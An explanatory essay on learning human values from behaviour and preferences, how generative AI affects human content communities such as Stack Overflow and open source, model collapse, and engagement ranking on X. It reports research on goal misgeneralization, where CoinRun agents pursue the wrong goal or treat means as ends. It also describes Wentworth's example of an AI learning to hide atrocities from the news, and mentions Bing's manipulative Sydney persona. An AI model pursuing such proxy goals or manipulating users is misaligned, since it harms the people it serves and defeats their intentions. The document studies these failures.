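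AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) explains the idea with a house of cards. A visitor knows not to knock it down because nobody would put in the effort to build it without caring about it. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method beyond grid worlds by training neural networks to work backward from a state to the actions that probably led to it. The algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot. This inference depends on knowing what it takes to produce a given state. A folder of 500 polished songs used to be good evidence that somebody cared a lot about music. Once the inference accounts for song generators, the folder is much weaker evidence, even if a person did write all 500.

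### Judging finished answers

Chatbot developers mostly rely on a different kind of data. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed et al., 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. In the typical setup, a language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. The reviewers found that 79% of the papers did not define or describe values, and 82% used preferences in place of them. They agreed with each other only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, so some of their judgments are shaky. The review also covers only papers from 2016 to 2024. Better definitions of values would not remove every limitation of learning from these comparisons.

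Suppose a rater cares about two things, the quality $q$ of a response and the way somebody made it, $m$, so that $r = q + m$. With $\beta = 1$, the formula from Jeon and colleagues gives the probability that the rater picks response $A$ over response $B$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[q(A) + m(A) - q(B) - m(B)]}}$$

If the same model wrote both responses in the same way, $m(A)$ equals $m(B)$ and the terms cancel, so the rater's choices would be the same however much $m$ mattered. If the council asked residents to compare pairs of the generator's carols, for example, a system could learn a lot from their answers about which carols they prefer, but nothing about how much they value Thursdays.

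A learner can also fit such data too well. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, notes that the best explanation of the examples people give is "the things the humans would give as examples", including their mistakes. If people sometimes mistake a plastic strawberry for a real one, the best predictor of their labels will also label convincing plastic strawberries as real. Steiner contrasts inverse reinforcement learning, which he describes as copying whatever generated the data, with a cooperative version that treats the data as the work of somebody who knows the true reward and is trying to communicate it. The cooperative version comes closer to what people mean, but its designers still have to specify who that somebody is. Even then, the system may not learn anything that people would recognize as a value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based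 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards learned from demonstrations or feedback generally have no explicit link to particular values, so an auditor couldn't simply look up how much weight a system gives to participation.

The researcher Quintin Pope drew a more radical conclusion in an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He argued that the best way to reproduce something you don't fully understand is to reproduce the process that caused it. A photograph of a painting matches the original's colors more exactly than a painter's copy does. But if the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint turns out to matter, the painter's copy will match at least partly and the photograph not at all. Pope wanted AI to acquire values by a process like the one that forms them in people. Filan objected that a camera gives much finer control over whatever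 one can measure, and that a good camera is easier to get than a good painter. Pope conceded that the analogy fails there, but replied that in AI the alternatives to deep learning, which he thinks resembles human learning, barely work.

Pope's argument implies that the council should keep people singing in the choir because it doesn't know everything it values in the result. This is a reason for caution, but not for thinking that singing has final value, because a council that could list everything it valued would no longer need the precaution. The painting example also assumes that the copyist reproduces the right part of the process, but the original painter may have been looking at a person, while the copyist is looking at a painting.

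### Songs that always came with musicians

A better production model would rescue the landscape inference, but it can't settle what the town values about its choir. Let $r_{\text{song}}$ score a course of events by the good songs in it, and $r_{\text{play}}$ by the musicianship in it. Suppose that in every situation people have faced so far, each option offered both in the same proportion. With suitable units, the two functions then give every option the same score. Any model in which people's choices depend on those scores will make the data equally probable under both, and the likelihoods cancel:

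$$\frac{P(r_{\text{song}} \mid \text{data})}{P(r_{\text{play}} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(r_{\text{song}})}{P(r_{\text{play}})}$$

Ten pictures could move the odds from even to 30 to 1. Songs collected under this condition would not change the odds, even if there were ten million of them, because the two functions receive different scores only in a substitution case, where some option contains the songs without the musicianship.

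Shah and colleagues mention a related problem. People prefer an atmosphere with oxygen in it, but they have never had to do anything to get one, so an algorithm that infers preferences from signs of human effort will miss this one. In the same way, nobody had to make sure that good songs came from musicians, because there was no other way to get them.

People have always made music without producing good songs, in rehearsals, in the car and at karaoke. This is evidence that many of them enjoy it, although some of it may be practice for better songs later. Before music generators, however, there were hardly any good songs that nobody had performed. Past behavior can therefore show that people get something out of playing, but not what they would give up to keep playing once songs no longer required it. People have also written a great deal about why they play, and a language model can learn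 from that writing. It is probably the best historical evidence on the question. But most of those writers never had to choose between playing music and generating it, and what people say about a hypothetical generator may not match what they do with a real one.

Researchers have long known that behavior does not fully determine the reward function behind it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that one cause is potential-based shaping. Adding a bonus for every step toward some state, and subtracting it for every step away, changes the reward function without changing the behavior. Some methods avoid this ambiguity by making stronger assumptions, for example that reward depends only on states. This assumption is mathematically convenient, but it excludes the possibility that people value an action in itself, unless the description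 of the state records the action. The 2025 method instead fixes a normalization, a convention for choosing one reward function among the equivalent ones, and so allows rewards that depend on actions. The paper adds that if the model of behavior is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own.

Watching people in several environments can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that a reward function learned across several environments will work in a new one, even if nobody can identify it completely, as long as the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in those environments. (Formally, the environments' transition matrices, which list how likely each action is to lead to each state, must be linearly independent.) But a thousand towns from before the generator would not differ in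 the way that matters here, because good songs required musicians in all of them.

### Agents that missed the coin

When two reward functions fit the data equally well, a learner can end up pursuing the wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game where it has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The agent could still get past the enemies and obstacles, but it was pursuing a goal that had coincided with reaching the coin only during training.

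Langosco and colleagues compare this to inverse reinforcement learning, where two reward functions can explain the same behavior until a new situation separates them. The analogy between CoinRun and the case of songs and musicianship is close but not exact, because the reward in CoinRun was correct throughout. The agent got ten points for the coin and nothing for reaching the end. A system that learns values from people also has to infer the reward, so it can infer the wrong reward or learn the wrong goal from the right one.

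In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The researchers then reversed the ratio, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. It had learned to treat a means as an end. A system built to value singing could make the same mistake by valuing rehearsals for their own sake when the town had only ever wanted recordings. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a simple example in which rewarding a means even slightly as if it were an end leads to very bad results by the person's real standards. They argue that common methods of learning rewards can introduce this mistake.

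The goal an agent learns depends partly on how easy that goal is to learn compared with the alternatives. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. If so, a system with access to the town's archive and play counts will probably learn to value recordings, because the archive contains every recording but very little information about what happens on a Thursday evening.

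The most effective remedy was to include some training levels that separated the goals. When the coin was in a random place in only 2% of levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it. Researchers who replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information from them, and turned back for coins that a standard agent left behind. This is encouraging, but without reward information, nothing in the new levels could indicate that the coin was the right goal, so that preference must have come from the agent's earlier training and the design of the algorithm.

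*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training objective. Ordinary training maximizes the average score, so an agent can do almost perfectly while failing every level where the goals call for different behavior, if such levels are rare enough. The alternative minimizes the largest expected regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, which focuses training on those rare levels. The paper proves that the ideal version is robust, and finds that agents trained with current versions do better than ordinarily trained ones but still sometimes learn the wrong goal. The method finds and emphasizes these levels, but somebody still has to supply the correct score for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain how AI systems draw the wrong lesson from their training.

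### Choices that may be mistakes

For the choir, the year after the generator arrives is a test like the level with the moved coin. If half the singers stop coming, they may only ever have wanted the recordings, or they may have valued singing but stopped because staying home was easier, as people often do with exercise. The singers who stay might love singing, or might come out of habit.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing people's behavior, however much of it, can't by itself determine what they value. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner (the part of a person that turns wants into actions) produces that behavior from that reward, because one can always define a planner that behaves this way whatever the reward is. So whatever an AI system does, the evidence can't rule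 out a reward function under which the system's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Preferring simple explanations of a person's behavior doesn't rule out absurd ones, three of which are about as simple as any explanation can be. The person might want nothing and act this way regardless, want to do exactly what they do at each moment, or want the opposite and always pick the worst option. A sensible explanation has to specify which biases people have and how strong they are. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to specify by how much. The proof that simplicity doesn't exclude the absurd explanations is solid, but the claim that sensible ones are much more complex rests, by the paper's own account, on mostly qualitative arguments.

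This problem is harder than the one with songs and musicians, which new situations could in principle resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

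Ambitious value learning means inferring what people care about well enough for an AI to pursue it better than they can, which requires a model of their mistakes. *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses one candidate, which assumes that people can be wrong in anything they do, but not in what they say about how they want their lives to go. For the choir, this would mean trusting a singer who says "I wish I still went on Thursdays" over the singer's attendance record. That seems right for many people, but some say they wish they still sang when they mean only that they would like to be the sort of person who sings. The discussion notes that the assumption could be wrong, and one commenter expects to be mistaken about how they want their own life to go.

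### What the values refer to

Even if the system gets past these problems and learns that residents value the choir's singing, it would still have to identify singing in the world. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he argues that people's values depend on latent variables, which people infer rather than observe, such as whether a smiling person is happy. People want others to be happy, not just look happy, but an AI that learns from their judgments has data only on how they react to appearances.

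Wentworth imagines an AI that asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person ranks worlds lower when the pictures include news of mass graves, so the AI may learn that the person wants to keep mass killings out of the news. In a much milder version, the town's system could play residents recordings from possible futures, and they might prefer the ones with people breathing between phrases and a chair scraping at the end. The residents would like these sounds because they suggest a room full of neighbors, but the system would learn to add chair noises.

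Asking residents to judge the system's actions instead of the results would avoid this only if they could predict those results. Some of what they value may also never affect their choices. Wentworth's example is the happiness of strangers whom one will never meet or influence. A resident might likewise be glad that the next valley has a choir but never have to make a decision about it. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls a broader version of this the value generalization problem. People care about far more than they can show through their actions, so an AI has to predict the rest from a small sample.

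Wentworth also asks what the system should do when somebody values a thing that doesn't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. Some people may value a soul in human music that no measurement could find. More often, the problem will be that it's unclear how an old concept applies to a new situation. Until recently, nobody had to decide whether typing a description and picking the best of twenty results counts as making music, or whether humming a tune that software turns into four-part harmony does. A system that learned "people value making music" from past data would have to classify these cases, and that data contains almost nothing on how people would classify them.

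### Data that would separate the two rewards

Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask for whatever feedback it expects to be most informative about the reward. In their tests, demonstrations worked best at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. By this standard, asking residents to compare two of the generator's recordings would not help answer the council's question, because both reward functions predict the same answer.

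Offering residents a choice between using the generator and taking part gives better evidence. Suppose a resident can join the choir on Thursday, which takes effort equivalent to losing half a unit of value, or stay home with equally good generated music. If the resident values only songs, at one unit each, joining is worth 0.5 and staying home 1. If the resident values only musicianship, also at one unit, joining is worth 0.5 and staying home 0. With $\beta = 2$, the resident joins 27% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. One decision to join multiplies the odds that the resident values musicianship rather than songs by about 2.7. Five independent decisions to join, which are far less data than ten million songs, multiply those odds by almost 150.

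Attendance at the choir is also easy to misread. Someone might join for the company, which the council could test by offering a social evening in the same hall with generated music. Someone else might stay home because of a bad back, so the council could move the rehearsal or pay for a taxi and see whether they come. Residents who never sing may still want the choir to exist, which attendance records won't show. The council could ask what they would contribute to the hall once recordings were free, though some would understate the amount in the hope that their neighbors would pay. In each case, the records have to include who made the music and how, because an entry like "carol, played twice" doesn't show whether anyone sang.

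Most value learning methods assume that the way a person chooses stays fixed while the system observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead studies how to infer the preferences of somebody who is still learning, as anyone is in the first months with a song generator. Some residents will be delighted and then bored, while others may miss the choir only after a winter without it. Early choices should count for less than later ones, but the council can't wait indefinitely. If it closes the hall in the meantime, nobody will be able to choose Thursday singing, and a system that takes the later data at face value will infer that the whole town prefers the generator.

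## What happens to later content when its makers lose their audience

If the council closed the choir's hall, its AI system would lose evidence of who likes to sing and would also get no new recordings to learn from. Generative AI can have the same effect on a community without any such closure, because it answers people who would otherwise have gone to the community's members.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, and programmers start to ask the chatbot instead. The people who write answers then have fewer readers, so they get less thanks and fewer job offers, and some stop. Fewer visitors stay long enough to learn to answer questions themselves. The company's next chatbot then has fewer new answers to learn from. Any of these steps could fail. Some people would happily write an answer that only the asker reads, and the company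 might find other data. So a fall in visits to the forum, which is easy to measure, doesn't by itself show that later chatbots will be worse.

### A small model of the loop

Suppose that 10% of a community's contributors leave each period, and that newcomers arrive in proportion to $r$, the share of users who still reach the community. If newcomers exactly replace the people who leave when everyone reaches it, the number of contributors $N$ changes like this:

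$$N_{t+1} = (1 - 0.10 + 0.10\,r)\,N_t$$

At full reach ($r = 1$) the group is stable. At half reach it shrinks by 5% a period, so after ten periods it is at about 60% of its original size ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

The result is sensitive to how many people leave. If the remaining contributors are devoted and only 5% leave each period, half the old rate of arrivals is enough to replace them. If the loss of readers drives 15% to leave each period, the group shrinks to 35% of its original size after ten periods. The model also leaves out the archive, which stays the same size as contributors leave. A chatbot that learned from the archive can keep giving good answers for some time, so users have little reason to come back while the community could still recover.

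### Question sites after ChatGPT

The best-studied case is Stack Overflow, a large question-and-answer site for programmers. Its weekly posts had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to about 60,000 in 2022 before ChatGPT came out that November, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) instead compared it with four similar sites whose users had less use for ChatGPT. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and two were mathematics sites, because the free version was still bad at mathematics. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over six months, and by about 25% by the end of that period. The comparison sites probably lost some posts to ChatGPT too, so the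 true effect is probably larger. By May 2024 Stack Overflow had only about 30,000 posts a week, but better chatbots had reached the comparison sites by then, which makes them a weaker baseline for the later decline.

The votes that posts received hardly changed, so ChatGPT did not remove only bad questions. Experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues connect this to the smaller audience an answer now gets. This is the most direct evidence that contributors respond to losing readers, but a simpler explanation is that they had fewer questions to answer.

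Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, predicted Stack Overflow's traffic from a weighted combination of other popular websites. They found that actual traffic after ChatGPT's release was about 12% lower than predicted, a difference of about a million visitors a day. Questions also fell compared with the same months a year earlier. But they found no decline in Reddit communities that dealt with the same programming topics, which they attribute to Reddit's stronger social ties. If they are right, people who come for the company as well as the answers are less likely to leave. However, their data end in March 2023, so the Reddit communities may have declined later.

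The two studies have conflicting findings about newcomers, who matter most for the long run. Burtch and colleagues found that the people still posting had increasingly old accounts, and concluded that newer users were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time posters fell by only about 8%, compared with about 21% for people with 1 to 100 earlier posts. The conflict may come partly from how the studies define newcomers, because a first-time poster can have a years-old account.

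In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed the site until 2025 and used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Basic questions declined mainly on topics with many earlier posts, where chatbots had the most training material. Because these figures are shares, they don't show that people now ask more advanced questions. If the total number of questions has fallen by more than about 72%, people ask fewer advanced questions too. With fewer basic questions, people who are learning to answer also get less practice.

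AI also makes answering easier. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wang and Zheng in which both questions and answers declined after communities, mostly Stack Overflow, banned AI-generated content. A ban meant to protect a community's contributors could therefore reduce contributions.

### Wikipedia and open-source software

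The evidence for the loop is much weaker on Wikipedia, even though volunteers write it and language models learn from it. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared languages where ChatGPT was available with languages where it wasn't. In most languages, the number of editors did not change significantly. In one test, edits fell significantly in four languages, but ChatGPT wasn't available in three of them (Farsi, Russian and Vietnamese), so something other than ChatGPT must have caused most of the decline.

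There is slightly more evidence of a change in reading. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found a small decline in views of some scientific categories in late 2024, but left open whether AI had caused it. Google now puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many search results. Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026) describes a University of Washington paper which found that these summaries reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. In the small model, a 5% loss of reach would leave Wikipedia with 95% of its contributors after ten periods, even if every reader came from search. The head of Wikimedia Norway says in Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-søk kan true Wikipedias modell* (2026) that AI search removes the foundation of Wikipedia's model. A 5% loss would hardly do that, but the loss could grow as more people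 stop at the summary.

The strongest case outside question sites is open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Many of its maintainers earn money or a reputation from users who read the documentation, report bugs and come across a paid product. "Vibe coding", in which an AI agent picks and assembles the code, lets people use the software without doing any of this. Downloads of Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages, have risen steadily, but its creator reports that visits to the documentation are down about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue is down close to 80% (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*).

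Koren and colleagues built an economic model of what happens if this becomes common. The share of users who work through an AI agent is

$$v = \frac{\zeta^{\theta}}{1 + \zeta^{\theta}}$$

where $\zeta$ is how productive the agent is compared with using the package directly, and $\theta$ is how readily users switch. With $\theta = 3.5$, which the paper uses as an illustration, an improvement in $\zeta$ from 0.8 to 1.2 raises the share from 31% to 65%. If those users bring the maintainers nothing, the average reward per user falls by half. The number of packages that developers share is proportional to this reward, so it falls by half too.

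Users gain from better tools but lose from having fewer and worse packages, and in the long run the losses are larger. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people switch more easily between direct and AI-assisted use of one package than between different packages, which seems plausible. In another version of the model, only professional developers use AI and everyone else still visits the projects directly. More people then start projects, and the average quality of the shared ones rises. Tailwind is a single case, and large companies usually buy through formal procurement instead of discovering a product in the documentation. Koren and colleagues say large companies accounted for over 69% of the market for open-source services in 2022.

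As of June 2025, *Beyond Code* (2025) had found no studies of how generative AI affected knowledge sharing among open-source developers. *Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) has since tracked about 38,000 freelance developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, from 2019 to 2025. These developers used to review and comment more on other people's projects in quarters when they produced more code, but after mid-2022 that link weakened by about 44%. Among 237 developers who also answered a survey, the change coincided with when they said they had adopted AI tools. The link weakened more for public requests for information and help with errors than for first contacts with strangers. This doesn't show that developers participated less, because the link would also weaken if they wrote twice as much code with AI and commented as often as before.

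### Training on generated data

Even where contributors leave, later AI systems suffer only if developers can't find other training data. The obvious substitute is the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that training on this output can cause *model collapse*. Each model learns from the output of the one before, and errors build up until the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

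When models learn from other models' output, rare features disappear first. Suppose that one carol in a hundred uses an unusual harmony, and that a model generates 100 carols to train its successor. The chance that none of them has the harmony is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In that case, a successor trained only on those carols has no example of it, and neither does any model after it. Shumailov and colleagues tested this process by training a small language model on Wikipedia text, having it continue every passage, and training the next model on the continuations. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about translation into more than 100 languages. But when they kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance got only slightly worse.

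In practice, developers don't throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new synthetic data to everything that came before. In a simple linear model, where the effect can be calculated, the error after $n$ generations grows in proportion to

$$\text{replace: } n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: at most } \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

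The second sum stays small because the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data and adds to the squared error in proportion to the square of that share. After 100 generations, replacing the data multiplies the error by 100, while accumulating it multiplies the error by less than 1.64. In experiments with small language models, the error likewise rose when the researchers replaced the data and stayed level or fell when they kept it. With pictures of faces, keeping the data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses still tended to disappear.

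This supports the case for human makers less than it may appear to, because the original data in the language experiment were children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Keeping that data prevented collapse even though humans hadn't written it.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict the result. It finds that mixing real and synthetic data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explain that such disagreements are common because researchers define collapse differently. They found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to an error that grows without limit. Both sides can be right, because generated data can make a model somewhat worse without making each generation worse than the last. Schaeffer is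 not neutral, having also worked on the accumulation paper, but the position paper acknowledges that the loss of rare data is a real threat.

Keeping old data also can't supply new information. An archive from 2022 contains no answers about software released in 2026. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies a process in which developers collect new real data at every step, and finds that collapse does not occur if this data gets enough weight. This ongoing collection is closer to what a forum provides than a fixed archive is. The finding supports continuing to gather fresh information, though the information need not come from a forum.

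### What developers still need people for

Developers already train models on large amounts of generated text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models trained on up to 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 10 trillion of them synthetic. The synthetic data include worked reasoning for 250 million math problems. The largest model roughly matches leading open models of similar size, although it trails slightly on general knowledge. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for another model, most of them made by rephrasing web pages.

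Much of this synthetic text starts from something that people wrote. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that text generated from scratch was worse for training than every kind of rephrased text it tested. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that the supply of good human text no longer grows as fast as the computing power available for training. Its method reworks a limited stock of human text, and when small models were trained on the result, it replaced 5.2 times as much fresh text as plain repetition did.

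*It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, describing a fully synthetic dataset of almost 80 billion tokens built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with about 600 million parameters trained on it came within five percentage points of a similar model on multiple-choice tests and within one point on open-ended ones. The dataset's models needed 80 to 700 times fewer training tokens than the models they were compared with. They did worse on tests of broad web knowledge, which the paper attributes to the limited range of sources. The dataset still needs some human writing, though far less than a web crawl does. Volunteers wrote the Wikipedia articles and picked out most of them as especially important, and the researchers used a leading language model to produce examples for their generators.

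These methods make another page of ordinary prose less valuable, because a model can produce any number of variations on the pages AI developers already have. But they may make a report of something new more valuable, because a developer can turn one programmer's description of a bug in last week's release into hundreds of training examples. So the argument that AI developers need human makers is strongest for recent, rare and local knowledge, and weakest for the common questions that have mostly disappeared from Stack Overflow.

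Developers have other sources even for new knowledge. A model can read official documentation, run code to see whether it works, and learn from its users' conversations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that those conversations belong to the company that runs the model, so the public can lose a shared archive while the company's own supply improves. Each developer also has a reason to let its competitors pay for a forum that all of them learn from. A developer that does pay might hire a few hundred experts to write answers in private, which would maintain the supply of answers but give beginners nowhere to learn from experienced programmers.

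### If culture stops depending on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues think that a similar change could happen to culture as a whole. They treat ideas, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed people to carry it. Customs that badly harmed their communities tended to disappear along with those communities, which limited how harmful culture could become. AI may weaken this limit because it is the first technology that could replace people in making, spreading and selecting culture.

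Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. People did most of the spreading, so the case shows only part of what the argument predicts. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder future in which human culture flourishes but loses influence. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and a wider reach than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

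*Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people might not notice such a change, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. Children who grew up with generated carols might never miss the choir. The paper's claim that people can't recognize this kind of loss is too strong, since George Sturt recognized it in the wheelwright's shop and wrote a memoir about it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The best available evidence, from Stack Overflow, concerns one fairly narrow kind of writing. But if Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, the need for human makers has protected people as well as the supply of content, and people would lose that protection once content could be made without them.

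### How long the supply reason lasts

The company behind the choral generator might still need the town's choir. If new recordings teach the generator harmonies it would otherwise lose, or songs written after its training data ended, the company has a good commercial reason to help pay for the hall. The evidence suggests that many AI developers now have similar reasons to support the people whose work they train on, even if they would prefer somebody else to pay. But the company would lose that reason in the strict substitution case, where it could rework its old recordings year after year and get equally good music.

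## Engagement metrics and recommender systems

Most people who post their work online depend on a recommender system, software that chooses which songs, videos or posts to show each user. The system's objective affects who finds an audience, and therefore who keeps making things, even where they don't compete with AI-generated content. That objective usually relies on *engagement metrics*, which are measures of user behavior such as clicks, watch time and replies.

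### How a feed ranks posts

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published an unusually detailed example. In August 2026 it released the code for its main feed, including the numbers that weight different signals, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. When a user $u$ opens the app, a model predicts how likely that user is to take each of many actions $k$ on each candidate post $p$. The system multiplies each probability by a weight $w_k$, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

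$$\text{score}(u, p) = \sum_k w_k \, P(k \mid u, p)$$

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the August weights. A like counts 0.5, a reply 5, and copying the post's link 20, while clicking "not interested" counts −43.2. Suppose the town's choir posts a carol, and a resident posts a complaint that the choir's hall is a waste of council money. With some invented probabilities for one user, the scores come out like this:

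| Action | Weight | Chance, carol | Points, carol | Chance, complaint | Points, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 5% | 0.250 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.3% | −0.130 |
| Total | | | 0.097 | | 0.180 |

The complaint ranks higher because the expected replies outweigh everything else, even though this user is less than half as likely to like it and three times as likely to dismiss it.

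These weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, not the number of times people have already taken it. Some users misread the −234 weight for a report to the moderators as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov notes that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. The real system also makes more predictions than the table lists, about sixty according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code. It then adjusts the totals, for example by marking down an author's second and third posts so that nobody fills the whole feed.

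X can change the weights at any time, and often does. In 2023 a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. By August 2026 it counted as much as five. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that the penalty for "not interested" has since grown in four steps, from 43.2 to 55.72. So the weights partly reflect the company's changing judgment about which behavior to encourage.

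Publishing the weights doesn't show how they affect anyone's audience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* made this point about the 2023 release. Doubling a post's score might multiply its reach by less or more than two, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system reacts to their responses.

### What the counts leave out

Every term in the formula describes something a user might do when they see a post. Watch time can indicate interest, but it also accumulates when people are confused, appalled or asleep. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis, rewarding involuntary behavior such as pausing amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at. X now gives 0.004 points for each second it expects a user to spend on a post, so about two minutes of expected viewing adds as much as a like predicted with certainty.

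Similarly, a reply is a trace of conversation. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) uses an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle to explain what such traces miss. A wink and a twitch are the same movement of the eyelid, and only someone who knows the intention and the social setting can tell them apart. Likewise, "my grandmother used to sing this" and "stop wasting our money" each add one to a reply count. Schmer-Galunder calls optimizing for behavior without its context "thin alignment".

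X has tried to favor replies that are part of real conversations. In July 2026, it began ranking replies from people a user follows higher in the comments, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. It also raises the weight of an expected reply from 5 to 20 when two people follow each other and one of them writes an original post. These changes probably favor real exchanges, but the formula still rewards the reply itself, so two friends would earn the same points if chatbots wrote their replies to each other.

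The formula leaves out even more about the maker. It has no term for how anyone made the post. If users would react the same way to the choir's carol and the generator's, the two get the same score, even though forty people rehearsed the first for a month and one person typed a sentence to produce the second. The formula also omits what the reactions mean to the maker. A singer might care more about one message from a former music teacher than about a thousand plays from strangers.

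Scoring each user separately leaves out a third thing, the experience an audience shares. If half the town hears the same carol in December, people can talk about it in the bakery. If a feed instead finds each resident a different carol that suits them slightly better, every individual score rises, but residents have less to talk about with each other.

### What users say they want

One possible defense of engagement ranking is that people's behavior shows what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including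 whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

Twitter's own experiments had already found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site than the chronological feed did. But users rated the tweets the algorithm selected only slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary), and they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. Extra time on the site is therefore poor evidence of extra satisfaction.

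Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So asking people what they want can produce a feed that is more comfortable but no fairer to their opponents. The pool of tweets was small, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it, so a platform that could choose from all tweets might do better.

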